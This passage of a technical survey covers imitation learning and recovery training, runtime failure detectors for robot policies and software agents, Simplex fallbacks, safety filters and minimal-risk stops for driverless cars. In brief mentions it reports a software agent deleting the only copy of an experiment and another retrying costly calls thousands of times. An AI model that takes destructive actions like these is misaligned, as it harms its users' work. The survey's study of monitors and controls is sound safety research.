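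Labelling a DAgger run is hard for human experts because they have to name the right steering angle without observing its effect, whereas someone driving a car can feel it respond and adjust. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to train a robot to separate one object from a group, each using both ordinary demonstrations and DAgger. With 60 runs of training data, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Those trained with DAgger succeeded only 40% of the time, and the labels people gave were often inconsistent.

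The robot's bad runs also led to states that required complicated manoeuvres a good policy would never have to perform. Learning these manoeuvres can take up data and capacity needed for the ordinary task. The researchers constructed an example in which a policy trained on demonstrations reaches the best solution with enough data, while DAgger may settle on a worse one.

They also compared the methods on 100 small simulated mazes, using a perfect expert to avoid the problems of a human one. DAgger was clearly better when the policy was too simple to copy the expert, but the two methods performed about equally well when the policy was flexible enough. This fits the later theory of Foster and colleagues, in which cloning does well if the expert is among the candidate policies.

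Letting a bad policy run during training can be dangerous. In the DART experiments with a simulated humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less reward than the expert. DART instead adds noise to the expert's commands, which reduced the reward by only 5%, and the two methods' final policies were about equally good. In a simulator, a fall does no harm, but a car can't be allowed to learn by crashing on public roads. Ross and colleagues let the expert control some of the steps in early rounds, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

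### Taking over from a robot

A person can also watch the robot and take the controls when it starts to go wrong. The training data then contains corrections from states the robot reached, and the person feels the effect of each command. Stepping in early keeps the robot out of the worst states. One widely used version is HG-DAgger. The HG stands for "human-gated", because the person decides when to step in.

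Hu and colleagues had the person first move the robot back to a familiar state and then complete the current part of the task, instead of completing it from wherever the robot was, as in the usual version. If a shirt collar has caught on the end of a hanger, for example, the person pulls the shirt away and starts the insertion again rather than trying to work the collar loose. The run ends once that part is complete, so that the data for later parts of the task doesn't come from states that the policy and the person produced together.

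Going back to an earlier stage of a task is often easier to learn than going forward. For example, a shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable positions, but there are very few ways for it to hang properly. Still, a method that treats human actions as the best way to finish the task would seem to have little use for going back, because it undoes progress.

Being able to retry after a mistake can make a robot much more likely to complete a task. Suppose a task has five parts, and each attempt at a part has an independent 50% chance of success. With one attempt at each part, the robot completes the task only 3% of the time. If it can always go back and try again, with up to four attempts at each part, it completes each part 94% of the time and the whole task 72% of the time. If going back works only nine times out of ten, it completes the whole task about 50% of the time.

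Hu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated assembly task and on two robot arms that hung shirts, sealed airtight lids and packed takeaway boxes. It beat the previous best results with a tenth of the data and collection time. It also did better than training on full demonstrations or on takeovers without the return to a familiar state. The learning objective was still plain imitation, so the improvement came from the data. Success rose steadily with the number of recovery manoeuvres the policy made during a run.

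The calculation assumes that the next attempt can turn out differently, but a robot that fails because it has misjudged the size of the collar may fail the same way every time. A policy that has learned to retry therefore also needs a criterion for stopping. The accounting agent with the corrupted record retried thousands of times, and the policies that Zeng and colleagues tested kept realigning a table leg without inserting it.

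### Language models that practise on their own text

Reinforcement learning can reduce a language model's exposure bias because the model trains on its own answers. Suppose it attempts a problem 100 times and receives a reward for each right answer. It makes no mistakes in 60 attempts and one mistake in each of the other 40, and it corrects four of those mistakes. Training then makes the steps in the 64 successful attempts more likely, including the four corrections.

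If the model never corrects a mistake, there is no correction to reinforce, and training can only make the mistake rarer. The reward is also a single score for the whole attempt. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that such a reward shows which attempts were better but not which words made them better.

*On-policy distillation* gives more detailed feedback. A weaker model, the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, grades every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this with a chess teacher who grades each of a beginner's own moves. Watching a grandmaster play is less useful, because the grandmaster's positions seldom occur in a beginner's games. The method resembles DAgger, since in both the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches, and the expert judges what to do there.

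*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) gives a common formula for the grade of a token:

grade = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student has just written a wrong sum. The student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.2 as the next word, and the teacher gives it 0.6. If the student writes "Wait", the grade is log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1, and training makes "Wait" more likely. If the student instead writes "So" and carries on, and it gave "So" a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gave it 0.05, the grade is about −2.3. The student therefore learns to correct this kind of mistake even if none of its answers ends up right.

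The best-known results are savings in training costs. McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model reached 70% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, with 1,800 hours of processor time instead of 17,920. That is a tenfold saving. The headline gives 30 times and other accounts give up to 100, presumably because they count different costs. The score measures final answers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from recovering after mistakes rather than making fewer.

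By 2026, training on a model's own output had become common. Fu, Huang and colleagues list public reports on the large language models Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as signs of this shift. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves the method to an earlier stage of training. A student model continues passages from ordinary training text, and a teacher model grades the continuations without anyone checking whether they are right. The teacher can be a copy of the student with extra information, such as a reference solution.

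The teacher still has to judge text it would not have written. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) warns that the student's text can be a noisy basis for the teacher's predictions. This is plausible because Cheng and colleagues found that many models became worse at solving a problem after reading a wrong draft. If the teacher would also have continued from the student's mistake, the student learns to carry on from it. The 2026 paper's remedy is to train partly on the teacher's correct answers, choosing those closest to the student's. This gives the teacher a clean context but brings back some of the old mismatch, because the student again learns from text it didn't write.

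*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, from Apple, compared the teacher model's guidance with an estimate of the ideal training signal. The match was much closer on the student model's wrong answers than on its correct ones, so the guidance was most useful where the student needed it. Long tasks may be harder, since *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of a later paper, reports that token-by-token grading becomes surprisingly unreliable on them.

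### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Training can't teach a system to recover from a mistake when recovery is impossible. On the mountain ridge, one misstep can ruin the rest of the walk. An expert can label the state that follows, but no action from there will repair the damage. DAgger's guarantee is therefore no better than behavioral cloning's in this case, and training can help only by making the first mistake rarer.

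The choice of reward also matters for software agents. The agent in the study by Rahman and colleagues deleted the only copy of an experiment. Training it with the benchmark score as the reward would have made it more likely to delete such files. Practicing in a disposable copy of the computer makes such a deletion harmless during training, but the reward must still count it as a failure.

### Triggers that nobody included

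Recovery training usually prepares a system for the results of a mistake better than for its causes. ALVINN's shifted images could teach the network to steer back to the middle of the road, whatever had made the vehicle drift, but only if the road looked familiar.

Pomerleau describes a dirt road with a ditch on its right and edges that were hard to see. The network learned to steer mainly by the position of the ditch. When the van drove the other way, the ditch was on the left, and the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. Shifting the training images had moved the ditch by a metre or so but never put it on the left.

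Bansal and colleagues' final network recovered from every off-centre start, but it was sometimes too aggressive in rare traffic situations, such as when trying to pass a slow car. They thought such cases would need extensive practice in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. That practice would still be limited to situations the simulator can produce.

Engineers can add a rare event to the training data only if they already know about it. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, noted that a four-minute training drive included few or no passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically when one appeared. He therefore modelled what such rare events look like and added them to the training images. After training on two miles of highway, the network drove 21.2 miles by itself at up to 55 miles per hour.

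## Detecting a departure before it becomes a failure

Recovery training can't include every event that might push a system off course, so engineers also build detectors that monitor the system while it works and raise an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. A useful alarm comes after the first mistake but early enough for a person or another program to prevent a failure.

There may be very little time to detect a departure before it becomes a failure. The lane-keeping car, drifting sideways at 70 centimetres a second, would cross 85 centimetres of free road in about 1.2 seconds, enough time for 12 camera images. In the failed agent runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step.

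### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

Many inputs unlike the training data are harmless, so a detector that flags all of them will raise false alarms. A car trained on roads with white lines may steer well between yellow ones, and its owner would soon switch off a detector that raised an alarm at every yellow line.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on five robot tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. In some runs they changed the scene, for example by using blocks of a different size. The robots sometimes succeeded in a changed scene and sometimes failed in an unchanged one, so a detector that only recognised changed scenes would have raised false alarms and missed some failures.

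A robot that starts in an unchanged scene can still drift into unfamiliar states, and a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs may catch this drift. It can't catch a failure in which every input looks familiar. The robot policies that kept lining up a table leg without inserting it probably failed this way.

### Distance from the training data

A detector can measure how unfamiliar an input is by comparing it with stored inputs from training or from successful runs. It usually compares *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the policy condenses camera images into, because a change to an image that barely affects its embedding is unlikely to affect the action. The score is the distance to the nearest stored embedding or cluster of embeddings.

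Römer and colleagues used a different method, *random network distillation*, which needs no stored examples after training. It uses two small networks. The first has random weights that never change, so it turns each embedding into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. Engineers train the second to reproduce those numbers on embeddings from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match for embeddings similar to those used in training, but differ more for unfamiliar ones because the second network wasn't trained on anything like them. The score is the distance between the two outputs.

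Distance alone is a rather poor way to tell successful runs from failed ones. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, a detector based on clusters raised a false alarm in 76% of successful runs. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested another distance measure on a simulated robot arm. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing scores 50%, and the distance measure scored 67% on tasks represented in the detector's data and 51% on new ones.

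### Disagreement between models and between plans

A detector can also compare several networks trained from different random starting points and use the spread of their answers as the score, as some pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning do. In the middle of the lane, five such networks might give steering angles between −1 and 1 degree. From 35 centimetres off-centre, where the recordings don't determine the answer, they might give −12, −5, 0, 3 and 9 degrees. This method takes a lot of computation for large policies, and networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

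Many robot policies choose partly at random, so a detector can draw several plans from one policy and compare them. The spread of the plans is a poor measure of the policy's uncertainty, because plans may differ widely when there are two good ways around an obstacle. Suppose five of ten plans steer 30 degrees left and five steer 30 degrees right. Their standard deviation is 30 degrees. Ten plans spaced evenly from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right have a standard deviation of 29 degrees, although this policy has no clear plan.

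*Entropy* separates the two cases. The detector sorts the plans into bins, here 10 degrees wide, and calculates −Σ p log p, where p is the share of plans in each bin. The entropy is 0.69 for the policy with two clear options and 2.30 for the undecided one. Römer and colleagues calculate the entropy for each future step of the plan and add up the results.

Plans made at different times can also conflict. Suppose the car's policy plans eight steering commands, carries out four and then plans again, so the old and new plans overlap by four commands. If the old plan had 2, 2, 1 and 1 degrees for those steps and the new one has 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average squared difference is 0.5. If the new plan instead has −5, −5, −4 and −4, the average is 37, and the policy is probably no longer following a consistent plan.

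*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes *Sentinel*, a monitor that compares successive plans in this way, but draws many plans each time and compares their distributions. The detector in *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the one plan the policy produces anyway. It combines the squared difference with the overall size of the planned movements, since oversized corrections often precede a failure. A small network with memory turns the two numbers into a probability of failure.

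A policy can be consistent and wrong, like the car that steadily follows an exit ramp it has mistaken for its lane. Sentinel therefore has a second part, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) that judges whether the task is progressing. In a simulated test by Park and colleagues, a monitor of this kind took 2.3 seconds per judgment, during which the drifting car would move 1.6 metres sideways. The monitor's balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 84% for their own detector, which took a thousandth of a second.

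### Activity inside the policy

*SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the internal activity of robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. According to *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a small network uses the numbers from a late layer of the policy to estimate the risk that the run will fail. Engineers train this network on earlier runs, each labelled as a success or a failure.

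Because the label applies to the whole run, if a robot picks up a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Park and colleagues changed the training to avoid this. Their detector only has to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one, and give higher scores, on average, after the sharpest rise in score in a failed run than before it. In simulation, this improved balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with labelling every step alike.

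These detectors, like the one by Huang and colleagues, need recorded failures to learn from. Collecting failures can be dangerous outside a simulator, so Römer and colleagues designed *FIPER*, which needs only successful runs. It computes two scores, each summed over the most recent steps. The first measures how unfamiliar the inputs are, using random network distillation, and the second measures the entropy of the policy's plans. *FIPER* raises an alarm only if both are high, so an unfamiliar input doesn't trigger it if the policy still has a clear plan.

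### How high to set the threshold

All of these signals are numbers, and engineers must decide how high a number triggers an alarm. A false-alarm rate that looks small for a single step can be far too high for a whole run. Suppose a detector gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary steps, and the steps are independent. The chance that a successful run of 300 steps finishes without a false alarm is then 0.99^300, or about 5%, so about 95% of good runs contain at least one. To reduce that share to 5%, the detector would have to give a false alarm on only about one step in 5,800.

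The steps in a real run aren't independent. Consecutive camera images look alike, so false alarms cluster and spoil fewer runs than independent ones would, but the false-alarm rate per step doesn't show how many fewer. *Conformal prediction* avoids this problem by calibrating on whole runs. Huang and colleagues use a version of this method.

1. Engineers collect successful runs that played no part in training the detector, for example 99 of them.
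2. They record the highest score in each run.
3. They sort these 99 numbers and, for a false-alarm rate of 5%, take the 95th lowest as the threshold. In general, with n runs and a rate of α, they take the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In use, the detector raises an alarm as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, because it must rank in the top five to do so. Each run counts once, so its length and any clustering of false alarms don't change that chance.

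The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate this method can guarantee. With ten runs, even a threshold set at the highest score can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it while catching about 5% of the failures.

### Accuracy and warning time in robots

A robot's scores often start low and change as it works, so a single threshold can be too high early in a run. FIPER can use a threshold that varies over time, and Römer and colleagues compared three versions. The table gives averages over their five tasks. For the failures that FIPER caught, the last column shows when the alarm came, as a share of the task's time limit.

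| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, calibrated on whole runs | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Varying, calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Varying, calibrated separately at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The last version caught the most failures and gave the earliest warnings, and its balanced accuracy of 78% is the paper's main result. It is also the only one of the three without a guarantee for whole runs. The researchers picked it because it did best on these same tasks, and they chose versions of the other methods the same way, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

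A false-alarm rate of 35% is high for someone who has to respond to the alarms. If a robot fails in 10 of 100 runs, FIPER would catch about 9 of the failures but also interrupt about 31 of the 90 successful runs, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false.

An alarm at 30% of the time limit isn't necessarily early. A robot may drop a block in the first few seconds and keep moving until the time runs out, so the alarm could come well after the drop. The length of failed runs also helps some detectors. Sentinel's comparison of plans adds up its scores from the start of the run, and Römer and colleagues found that it recognises failed runs mainly because they last longer.

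Park and colleagues report better results for a real robot arm on two sets of tasks, one with cubes and one with kitchen objects. On tasks the detector had trained on, balanced accuracy was 97% for both sets. On new tasks, it was 91% with cubes and 97% with kitchen objects. They also report a score that gives less credit for later alarms. If they calculate it as Römer and colleagues do, the alarms came, on average, about 20–25% of the way through.

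Whether that is early enough depends on when the failures began. In the simulated tests, Park and colleagues used a language model to estimate this from video, and their detector's alarms came close to the estimated times. The detector therefore seems to detect failures as they start rather than predict them. Accuracy was also lower in simulation, at 71–89% on new tasks.

A detector may not transfer to a different robot. Huang and colleagues trained theirs in simulation, where it was better than SAFE at telling in the first quarter of a run whether the run would fail, especially on new tasks. They then tested it, without further training, on a real humanoid robot trying to pick up a toy pear or a milk carton. It was right in 11 of 24 trials, SAFE in 5, and a simplified version of Sentinel's comparison in only 1. All three did worse than the better of two fixed strategies, always raising an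 alarm or never raising one, which would be right in at least 12 of the 24.

### When the robot leaves its calibration data behind

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. If the lighting changes or the table is more cluttered, successful runs may all score higher, which causes false alarms. Failed runs may also score lower, so the detector misses them. Römer and colleagues aimed for false-alarm rates of 1–10% but also tested in changed scenes, which probably explains part of the 13% and 16% in the table above.

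Rajaprakash and colleagues measured how badly a detector can do after such a change. They calibrated SAFE on a real robot arm in ordinary scenes, then tested it with new objects, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught, up to a maximum of 1. With one robot policy, SAFE scored 0.41. Raising an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the test runs failed.

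Their remedy, SAFECAST, creates some of the change in advance. The researchers put distracting objects on the table, changed the background and reworded the instructions, then ran the policy again and added the new runs to the data for training and calibrating the detector. With the same policy, the score rose to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's score. With a second policy, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, above the constant alarm's 0.77.

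Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't restore the formal guarantee. It helps only if the real change resembles one they thought of, and recovery training has the same limitation with rare events.

### Catching an agent's mistake while it works

A software agent leaves a written record of its reasoning, commands and results, so another language model can act as the detector. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 600 agent runs, half of which had failed. They cut the runs off at various points, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the steps before the cutoff, and asked it whether the run had already passed the point of no return.

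When the detector flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of lost runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. The median warning time was zero steps, and it flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before the point of no return.

The requirements helped the monitor most with mistakes that look like normal work. When an agent had ignored an explicit requirement, the share of lost runs the monitor recognised rose from 3% to 22%. When the problem was in the environment, such as an outside obstacle the agent couldn't get past, the share rose only from 38% to 42%, because the agent's behaviour already made the trouble visible.

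The test may understate how much warning a monitor could give. The monitor had to judge whether the run was already lost, so "yes" could not be correct until it was. A monitor judging whether the latest step was a mistake might give more warning, but probably also more false alarms.

False alarms add up here as well. The monitor wrongly flagged 2–3% of the early sections of successful runs. If checks were independent, a monitor with a 2.5% false alarm rate that checked after each of 30 steps would interrupt slightly more than half of all successful runs. The true share is presumably lower, because each check covers mostly the same record as the one before.

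### Finding the first mistake afterwards

A mistake should be easier to locate when the whole run is available, including everything that went wrong later. Rahman and colleagues gave six large models complete records of agent runs and asked them to identify the first mistake. The table compares the models' answers on failed runs with the steps that human annotators had marked.

| Model | Software: exact step | Software: within three steps | Computer use: exact step | Computer use: within three steps |
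|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. On scientific tasks, where failed runs averaged only about 12 steps, the best result was 63.2%. Some of the misses may be matters of judgment, because the annotators didn't always agree on the step. Newer models may do better.

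Rahman and colleagues describe detecting whether a run failed at all as far easier, and report F1 scores of up to 70% for software and 88% for computer use. A judge that called every run a failure would have scored only slightly lower, at 68% and 86%, because about 51% of the software runs and 75% of the computer-use runs had failed.

The models also made different kinds of errors. On software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failures.

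### A small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, *Scout*, for this one job. It has 4 billion parameters and learned from 1,904 agent runs with every step labelled correct or incorrect. A larger model used the labels to write an explanation for each run. The researchers first trained Scout to imitate these explanations, then applied reinforcement learning to its own analyses.

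Most steps are correct, so the reward had to discourage a model from simply calling every step correct. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the share of correct steps that the model recognised as correct by the share of wrong steps that it recognised as wrong. Suppose 3 of a run's 30 steps are wrong. A model that calls every step correct gets 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A model that catches two of the three mistakes and wrongly flags 3 of the 27 correct steps gets 0.67 × 0.89, or about 0.59. This product makes up 70% of the reward for a failed run, and the other 30% depends on whether the model recognised that the run had failed.

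Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large models do, including in scientific tasks, which it was not trained on. They also used it to choose between several attempts at the same task. Scout estimates the probability that each finished run is correct, and the run with the highest estimate becomes the agent's answer.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose instead, the rate was 84.3%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so Scout's gain is seven or eight tasks. Most of Scout's training runs came from an earlier version of the same benchmark, which may have helped.

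The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, while another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% on its first attempt. On BixBench, the rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

Choosing between finished runs makes a good result more likely, but it doesn't interrupt a bad run. The agent also has to make each attempt in a separate copy of the computer, because picking the best of five runs doesn't restore a database that another run deleted. Rahman and colleagues suggest using a model like Scout during a run, so that the agent can stop and reconsider at the first mistake. Because the point of no return can come so soon after that mistake, the model would often have to check every step before the agent took the next one.

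## Stopping, falling back and undoing

After an alarm, the deviation keeps growing until a person or another program stops the system or brings it back on course. Suppose a deviation of 0.1 grows by 10% per step and recovery is possible up to 1.0. After k steps it is 0.1 × 1.1^k, which reaches 1.0 at k = ln(10) / ln(1.1), or about 24 steps. At ten steps a second, that leaves about 2.4 seconds for the detector to raise the alarm, for control to pass to a fallback (a simpler action or controller that replaces the main policy), and for the fallback to start working.

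Most of this time passes while the deviation still looks small. A detector that triggers only when the deviation reaches 0.5 uses up 17 of the 24 steps. Catching the deviation at 0.05 instead of 0.1 gains only seven steps, as does a fallback that can handle twice the deviation. Slowing the growth from 10% to 5% per step helps far more, giving the system 47 steps instead of 24.

People are often too slow for this. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed research on self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over in difficult situations. In an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds, and the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Even if the detector in the example worked instantly, the deviation would reach 1.3 in 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle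 manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, which would leave about 1.3 seconds for everything else.

These times run from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake, so they don't include the recovery. Some drivers take much longer than average. An earlier request helps only up to a point, because drivers may treat a very early one as a false alarm.

### A simple controller in reserve

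When there is no time for a person to step in, a second controller can take over. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that can keep the machine out of danger, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally wanted the design as a safe way to test new controllers on machines where a failure could be dangerous.

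The simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The capable controller can be a neural network or a person, and no one has to understand it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) opens with a case in which a pilot was in trouble at 9,000 feet and an automatic system recovered the aircraft just as the instructor was making his third panicked radio call.

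The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose the lane-keeping car's simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, or 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The controller can therefore avoid a collision whenever the nearest obstacle is at least v²/10 metres away.

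The monitor keeps the car inside this region by checking each command one step ahead. If the network commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second, the car will travel 2 metres in that time and then need 41.2 metres to stop. If the obstacle is less than 43.2 metres away, the monitor has to reject the command and brake now.

This calculation depends on the road surface. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared and need 67 metres to stop. A monitor that assumes a dry road would then switch too late, while one that always assumes a wet road would brake 27 metres too early on dry days.

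*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off for mobile robots that follow a path. The method works out the safe region during operation to suit current conditions, and can switch between several simple controllers. The robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and also when its capable controller was a policy trained by behavior cloning.

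A fallback helps less if it has the same fault as the system it replaces. If a monitor relies on the same camera network that failed to detect an obstacle, it will calculate a safe distance to the wrong object. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that running extra copies of a learned component gives little protection, because the copies can all make the same mistake. Components that use different algorithms or kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together.

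### Finding the states a fallback can handle

For a car that only brakes, a formula is enough to work out when it can still stop safely. For a more complicated machine, engineers can in principle calculate in advance every state from which it can still be kept safe, but the work soon becomes impossible as variables are added. An aircraft model with eight variables and 100 values for each would have 10^16 combinations to check.

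Checking only the current state while the machine is running takes much less computation. One method, real-time reachability, calculates where the machine could go in the near future within the computing time available between decisions.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a level 180-degree turn as the fallback for an aircraft. The software repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated aircraft completes the turn while staying within all its limits.

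The safety margin is the smallest margin at any point in the simulation. Suppose an aircraft is 900 feet above its minimum altitude but diving. If the simulated aircraft drops to 200 feet above the minimum before it levels out, the margin is 200 feet.

### Changing one command at a time

A Simplex monitor replaces the capable controller completely, whereas a *safety filter* keeps it running and changes only the commands that would lead out of the safe region. Many filters choose the safe command closest to the one the controller requested. In the braking example, with the obstacle 43 metres away, the Simplex monitor would brake at full strength, while a filter of this kind would only reduce the acceleration from 3 to about 2.4 metres per second squared.

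Singletary and colleagues use a simpler calculation that blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command.

The weight λ is e^(−β × margin), where β sets how early the filter steps in. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control, but λ rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero, where the fallback has full control. Suppose the pilot rolls towards forbidden airspace at 20 degrees a second and the fallback would roll away at 10. The aircraft still rolls towards the airspace at 5 degrees a second when λ is 0.5, but rolls away at 2.5 degrees a second when λ is 0.75.

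Tests of the filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024 covered 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits, but the aircraft never left its permitted airspace, and in the altitude test it stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

The aircraft exceeded its acceleration limit of 4 g (four times the force of gravity) by a fraction of a g. The filter had limited the command to 4 g, but the real aircraft overshot it, which the simplified model didn't predict. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between pilot and filter. Near the minimum altitude, the filter stepped in earlier than it needed to.

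Having a pilot try to break the limits is a demanding test of whether a filter can handle bad commands, but it doesn't show what would happen if the filter received wrong information about the aircraft's position or speed. Singletary also runs a company that develops this technology.

### When a stopped car is still in danger

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a driverless car can stop. The engineering organisation SAE calls this stopped state a *minimal risk condition*, which it defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*).

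A minimal risk condition can be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026) explain in *Automated vehicles* that it is only the least risky option available at the time. A car standing in a motorway lane is usually in danger because other traffic is much faster. The hard shoulder is usually safer, and stopping on a city street is less dangerous than stopping in a motorway lane.

How suddenly a car stops also matters, because the car behind can hit it. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a time gap at least as long as its driver's reaction time. With a gap of one second and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, an emergency stop by the car in front causes a crash. Some of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

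Pulling over isn't always better. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while doing it. A car may also have no suitable fallback where it needs one. Brettin and colleagues describe a driverless car that needs a remote operator to guide it through a construction site. If the connection fails halfway, the car is left without help in a place its own software can't handle. They propose letting the car go only where it could still reach an adequate stop without the operator.

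After the stop, a remote operator may have to decide whether to leave the car there, return it to traffic or move it slowly to a better place. Moving it can make things worse. A damaged car might swerve into the next lane, the connection might drop, or other drivers might not expect a stationary car to move. Kröger and Brettin reasoned through scenarios with a small group of experts, so their analysis shows how stops can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often they do.

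Some of this danger arises because the rules define an acceptable stop too loosely. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues for a minimum standard, after Waymo cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. He suggests that a car may not count as fully driverless within its area if it simply pauses in traffic to wait for remote help where a human driver wouldn't.

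The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, SAE's *ADS* (2026) proposed revising the draft rules and noted that they did not define an unsafe place to stop or require manufacturers to report when a vehicle stopped in one.

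A stop can also endanger people outside the car. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* called on companies to fix a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, including blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters. These cars may not have been making minimal risk stops, but a minimal risk stop in the wrong place can also block an ambulance.

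### Limits and approvals for software agents

A software agent is usually easier to stop than a car, although stopping it may leave a job half done. For example, if an agent stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, neither database is complete.

For each of the 95 failed agent runs they studied, Wang, Wen and colleagues also used a language model to assess which controls could have both detected the error and reached the affected part of the system, and which would have been the most direct.

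| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 70 | 11 |
| Task and permissions fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or web pages | 41 | 17 |
| Rules for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |

Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the table shows where each might help but not how many failures it would prevent. The table includes only failed runs, so it also can't show how often a control would have interrupted a successful one.

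Engineers commonly limit spending and repeated attempts, and the case for doing so rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.30 each, so a $500 limit would have stopped it after about 150 calls, in less than a minute. To enforce such a limit, the system has to count calls as the agent makes them rather than rely on the bill.

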